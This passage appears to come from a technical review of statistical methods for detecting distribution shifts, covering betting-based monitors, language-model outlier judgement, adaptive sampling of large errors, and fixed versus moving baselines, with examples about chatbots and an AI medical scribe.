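Şenol chose the metrics in advance, whereas the monitor in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) learns what to measure as data arrive. A monitor that can search for any difference will eventually find one by chance. The method controls this risk by treating detection as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

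The monitor starts with a calibration set, typically 30 observations $Z_1,\dots,Z_{30}$ from before any change. Before each new observation $X_t$ arrives, the monitor uses past data to choose a scoring function $f_t$ that should give higher scores after a change. The return on the bet is the new score minus the average score of the calibration set:

$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} f_t(Z_i).$$

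The monitor's wealth, which measures the evidence for a change, is then

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + 0.5\,r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

It raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold, such as 300.

If nothing has changed, new scores match the calibration average in the long run, so the average return is zero. The wealth grows on average only because the formula adds one unit at each step. After 300 observations it averages 300, so the average run length to a false alarm is at least 300. This holds for any scoring functions, as long as the monitor chooses them using only past data and never the calibration set.

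The guarantee is approximate because 30 observations give only an estimate of the true average score. Zhou and colleagues prove that the guarantee becomes exact as the calibration set grows. In simulations with 30 observations, the average run length was longer than the target in nearly every setting.

#### Outliers and the calibration set

The scores lie between 0 and 1, so even the most extreme observation multiplies the wealth by at most 1.5, which limits the effect of outliers much as clipping does. If the wealth starts at zero, it takes at least 12 observations to reach the alarm threshold of 300, and a single outlier can trigger the alarm only if the wealth has already reached 199. This limit also slows the response to a sudden large shift, which a clipped CUSUM chart can detect in about three observations.

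Deleting valid outliers from the calibration set would weaken the guarantee. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's normal responses are unusual, and the scoring function gives them 1 and all others 0. Removing the unusual responses from the calibration set lowers its average score from 0.1 to 0, so the monitor's bets gain wealth on average even when nothing has changed. Its average wealth would reach 300 after about 56 observations instead of after 300 observations. As with control limits, removing valid outliers from the baseline causes false alarms.

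#### Results on three datasets

Zhou and colleagues compared several versions of their monitor with other monitors that looked for a fixed kind of change. One version used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. Another had a language model propose yes/no questions about the data, and a third combined the two.

| Data | Change | Fastest version of the monitor |
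|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share mentioning ambiance rises from 52% to 88% | Yes/no questions |
| Bird photographs | Share with yellow bills rises from 17% to 64%, or with white crowns from 30% to 95% | Combination |
| Clinicians' edits to an AI scribe's notes | Update of the scribe's model | Combination and embeddings |

At the same intended false-alarm rate, the monitors that learned what to measure generally detected shifts faster than the fixed ones. One fixed monitor scored each observation by its distance from the centre of the calibration data, which is effectively an outlier score. But a review that mentions ambiance is hardly unusual when half of the earlier reviews also mentioned it. This kind of shift changes how often ordinary features occur, so deleting outliers would probably have little effect on detecting it.

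Only the scribe data involve a deployed AI system. The scribe drafts notes of patients' visits at the University of California, San Francisco, and clinicians correct them. The researchers monitored the rheumatology department's corrections for 60 days before and after a known update.

The yes/no questions helped explain the change. In one test stream, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60%. Many rheumatologists also reported that the update had reduced such information and improved the structure of the notes. The alarm had therefore detected an improvement. A filter that discarded the most heavily edited notes would have hidden part of this improvement by removing many of the worst drafts from before the update.

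The evidence on false alarms is weaker for the scribe data than for the other data. Zhou and colleagues ran monitors on unchanged streams of reviews and photographs and found no more false alarms than intended, but they did not run this check on the scribe data. They also did not directly check the versions that used a language model, relying instead on the fact that these use the same betting rules.

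The language model could create a false shift if more requests to it failed over time, so Zhou and colleagues retried failed requests instead of filling in a default answer. The yes/no version also costs more, at a median of $13.59 per scribe stream.

### Asking a language model to judge outliers

*CALM* (Devireddy and Huang, 2025) uses a language model to decide whether an outlier is a one-off event or the start of a lasting change. A forecasting model first predicts a range for each value and flags any value far outside it. The language model then receives the flagged value, the values before and after it, and the average of each group. If there are too few later values, the system waits for more.

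The language model labels each value "keep" or "remove". The system uses values marked "keep" to retrain the forecasting model, and replaces values marked "remove" with the forecast. The label affects what the forecasting model learns, but it comes after the original value has been flagged.

This design suits a system whose normal behaviour changes for acceptable reasons. If a chatbot starts to give worse answers, even a correct "keep" decision could be harmful, because retraining would lead the forecasting model to predict the lower quality. The operator should therefore also receive an alert. Devireddy and Huang suggest using the rate of "keep" decisions to choose when to retrain, and an operator could use the same rate to detect a shift.

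#### One example and the measured results

Devireddy and Huang illustrate the language model's reasoning with an example from a server. The server's processor load was around 30%, jumped to 95% and then settled at around 60%. The language model was given 25 values from before the jump and 25 from after it, and correctly chose "keep". This was an easy case because the average load had doubled. If a metric were recorded once a day, a decision based on 25 later values would take 25 days.

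The measured results come from a public collection of data such as freeway traffic. Devireddy and Huang retrained the forecasting model on the first 80% of each series and tested it on the rest. The number of datasets is 33 in their text but 45 in a figure caption. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen anomaly higher than a randomly chosen normal value, so an area of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

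Retraining improved most of the scores. The largest gain was from 0.499 to 0.851, and the largest loss was from 0.923 to 0.691. Devireddy and Huang compared the retrained forecasting model with one that had not been retrained, so these results do not isolate the benefit of the language model's judgements. To isolate it, they would also have needed to retrain the model without removing any outliers.

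*Text-Informed Training Data Filtering for Enhanced Virtual Flow Meter Performance* (2026) made that kind of comparison for industrial sensors. The models had the same design and faced the same test, differing only in how their training data was filtered. The average percentage error was 12.5% without filtering, 7.1% when a language model filtered the data using sensor readings alone, and 5.4% when it could also read operators' comments. This supports removing training data when there is information about the cause, but the comparison measured prediction accuracy, not how quickly a monitor detects a shift.

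### Tracking the largest errors

A monitor can track extreme values directly instead of removing them. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) presents a method for detecting when a prediction model starts to fail on a small group of inputs. The method is designed for cases where finding the right answers is expensive, so the operator can check only a few predictions at each step.

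One of their charts averages the $r$ largest errors among the predictions checked at that step:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}|e_t|_{(j)},$$

where $|e_t|_{(1)}$ is the largest error, $|e_t|_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on. An EWMA chart of this average raises an alarm when it rises too far. If $r$ is very small, isolated faults can cause false alarms. If it is too large, normal errors dilute the signal.

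The method also uses earlier errors to decide what to check next. It uses part of the budget to check inputs similar to those that produced large errors, choosing each earlier input with probability proportional to its squared error. An input with an error of three standard deviations is therefore nine times as likely to be chosen as one with an error of one standard deviation. The rest of the budget goes mainly to areas that the method has not checked recently. Deleting large errors would remove both the signal on the chart and the information about where to check next.

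Pyeon and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with 20 checks per step and limits that gave a false alarm every 200 steps on average. They introduced a change in a small part of the input space. The table gives the average delays for one of their four test functions when the method made 80% of its checks near earlier large errors.

| Size of change (standard deviations of the noise) | Delay when 1% of inputs changed | Delay when 3% of inputs changed |
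|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 steps | 76 steps |
| 2 | 41 steps | 19 steps |
| 3 | 18 steps | 7 steps |

When 1% of inputs changed, detection delays were on average 39% shorter than with random checks. The smallest of these changes was still hard to detect, since its average delay was more than half the average wait for a false alarm. The comparison with random checks and the table both use a chart of the errors' variance, but the chart of the largest errors gave very similar delays.

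A company could apply the same idea to human review of chatbot conversations by choosing more from topics with poor past scores, but it would still need to deal with measurement faults. If a fault gave one of 1,000 checked conversations an error of 40 standard deviations and the rest were normal, that conversation would determine about 62% of the targeted checks. Capping errors at five standard deviations when choosing what to check would reduce this to about 2%.

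#### When no value is extreme

Charts that track extreme values miss shifts made up of ordinary values. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) tests a method that measures how much new data falls outside every known pattern. The method detects new kinds of data well but cannot detect a change in the mix of familiar kinds. Such a change could occur if a chatbot's polite refusals became twice as common but each one looked normal. A test that compares whole distributions can detect this change, though it does not show what caused an alarm.

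A fixed cutoff can also fail when each observation consists of many numbers, as an embedding does. With 36 independent measurements, for example, a typical point is six standard deviations from the centre. On two of the paper's datasets, every normal point lay more than three standard deviations from the centre. A cutoff of three would therefore count every point as an outlier, and the count could not rise after a shift.

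### Fixed and moving baselines

Some AI systems are supposed to change, which makes their normal behaviour harder to define. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied simulated groups of AI agents that learn from each other. They found that a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning, while a moving baseline can shift along with a harmful change that is slow enough, so the change goes undetected.

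*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difference in how two fields set the expected mean in a CUSUM chart. In quality control, it is normally a target or an estimate from a separate baseline period. Researchers who study changes in machine-learning data more often use the average of all values so far, including the newest. Franck and colleagues consider it more reasonable to leave out the newest value, so that it does not affect the mean used to judge it.

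A moving baseline can hide a large change if each step is small. Suppose the chatbot's daily score falls by 0.02 points (0.01 standard deviations) a day, and the baseline is the average of the previous 60 days. The expected score then stays about 0.3 standard deviations below the baseline. That is less than the CUSUM chart's allowance of 0.5, so the fall alone never triggers an alarm. After 300 days, the score has dropped six points, from 80 to 74, and a fixed baseline would show the full drop.
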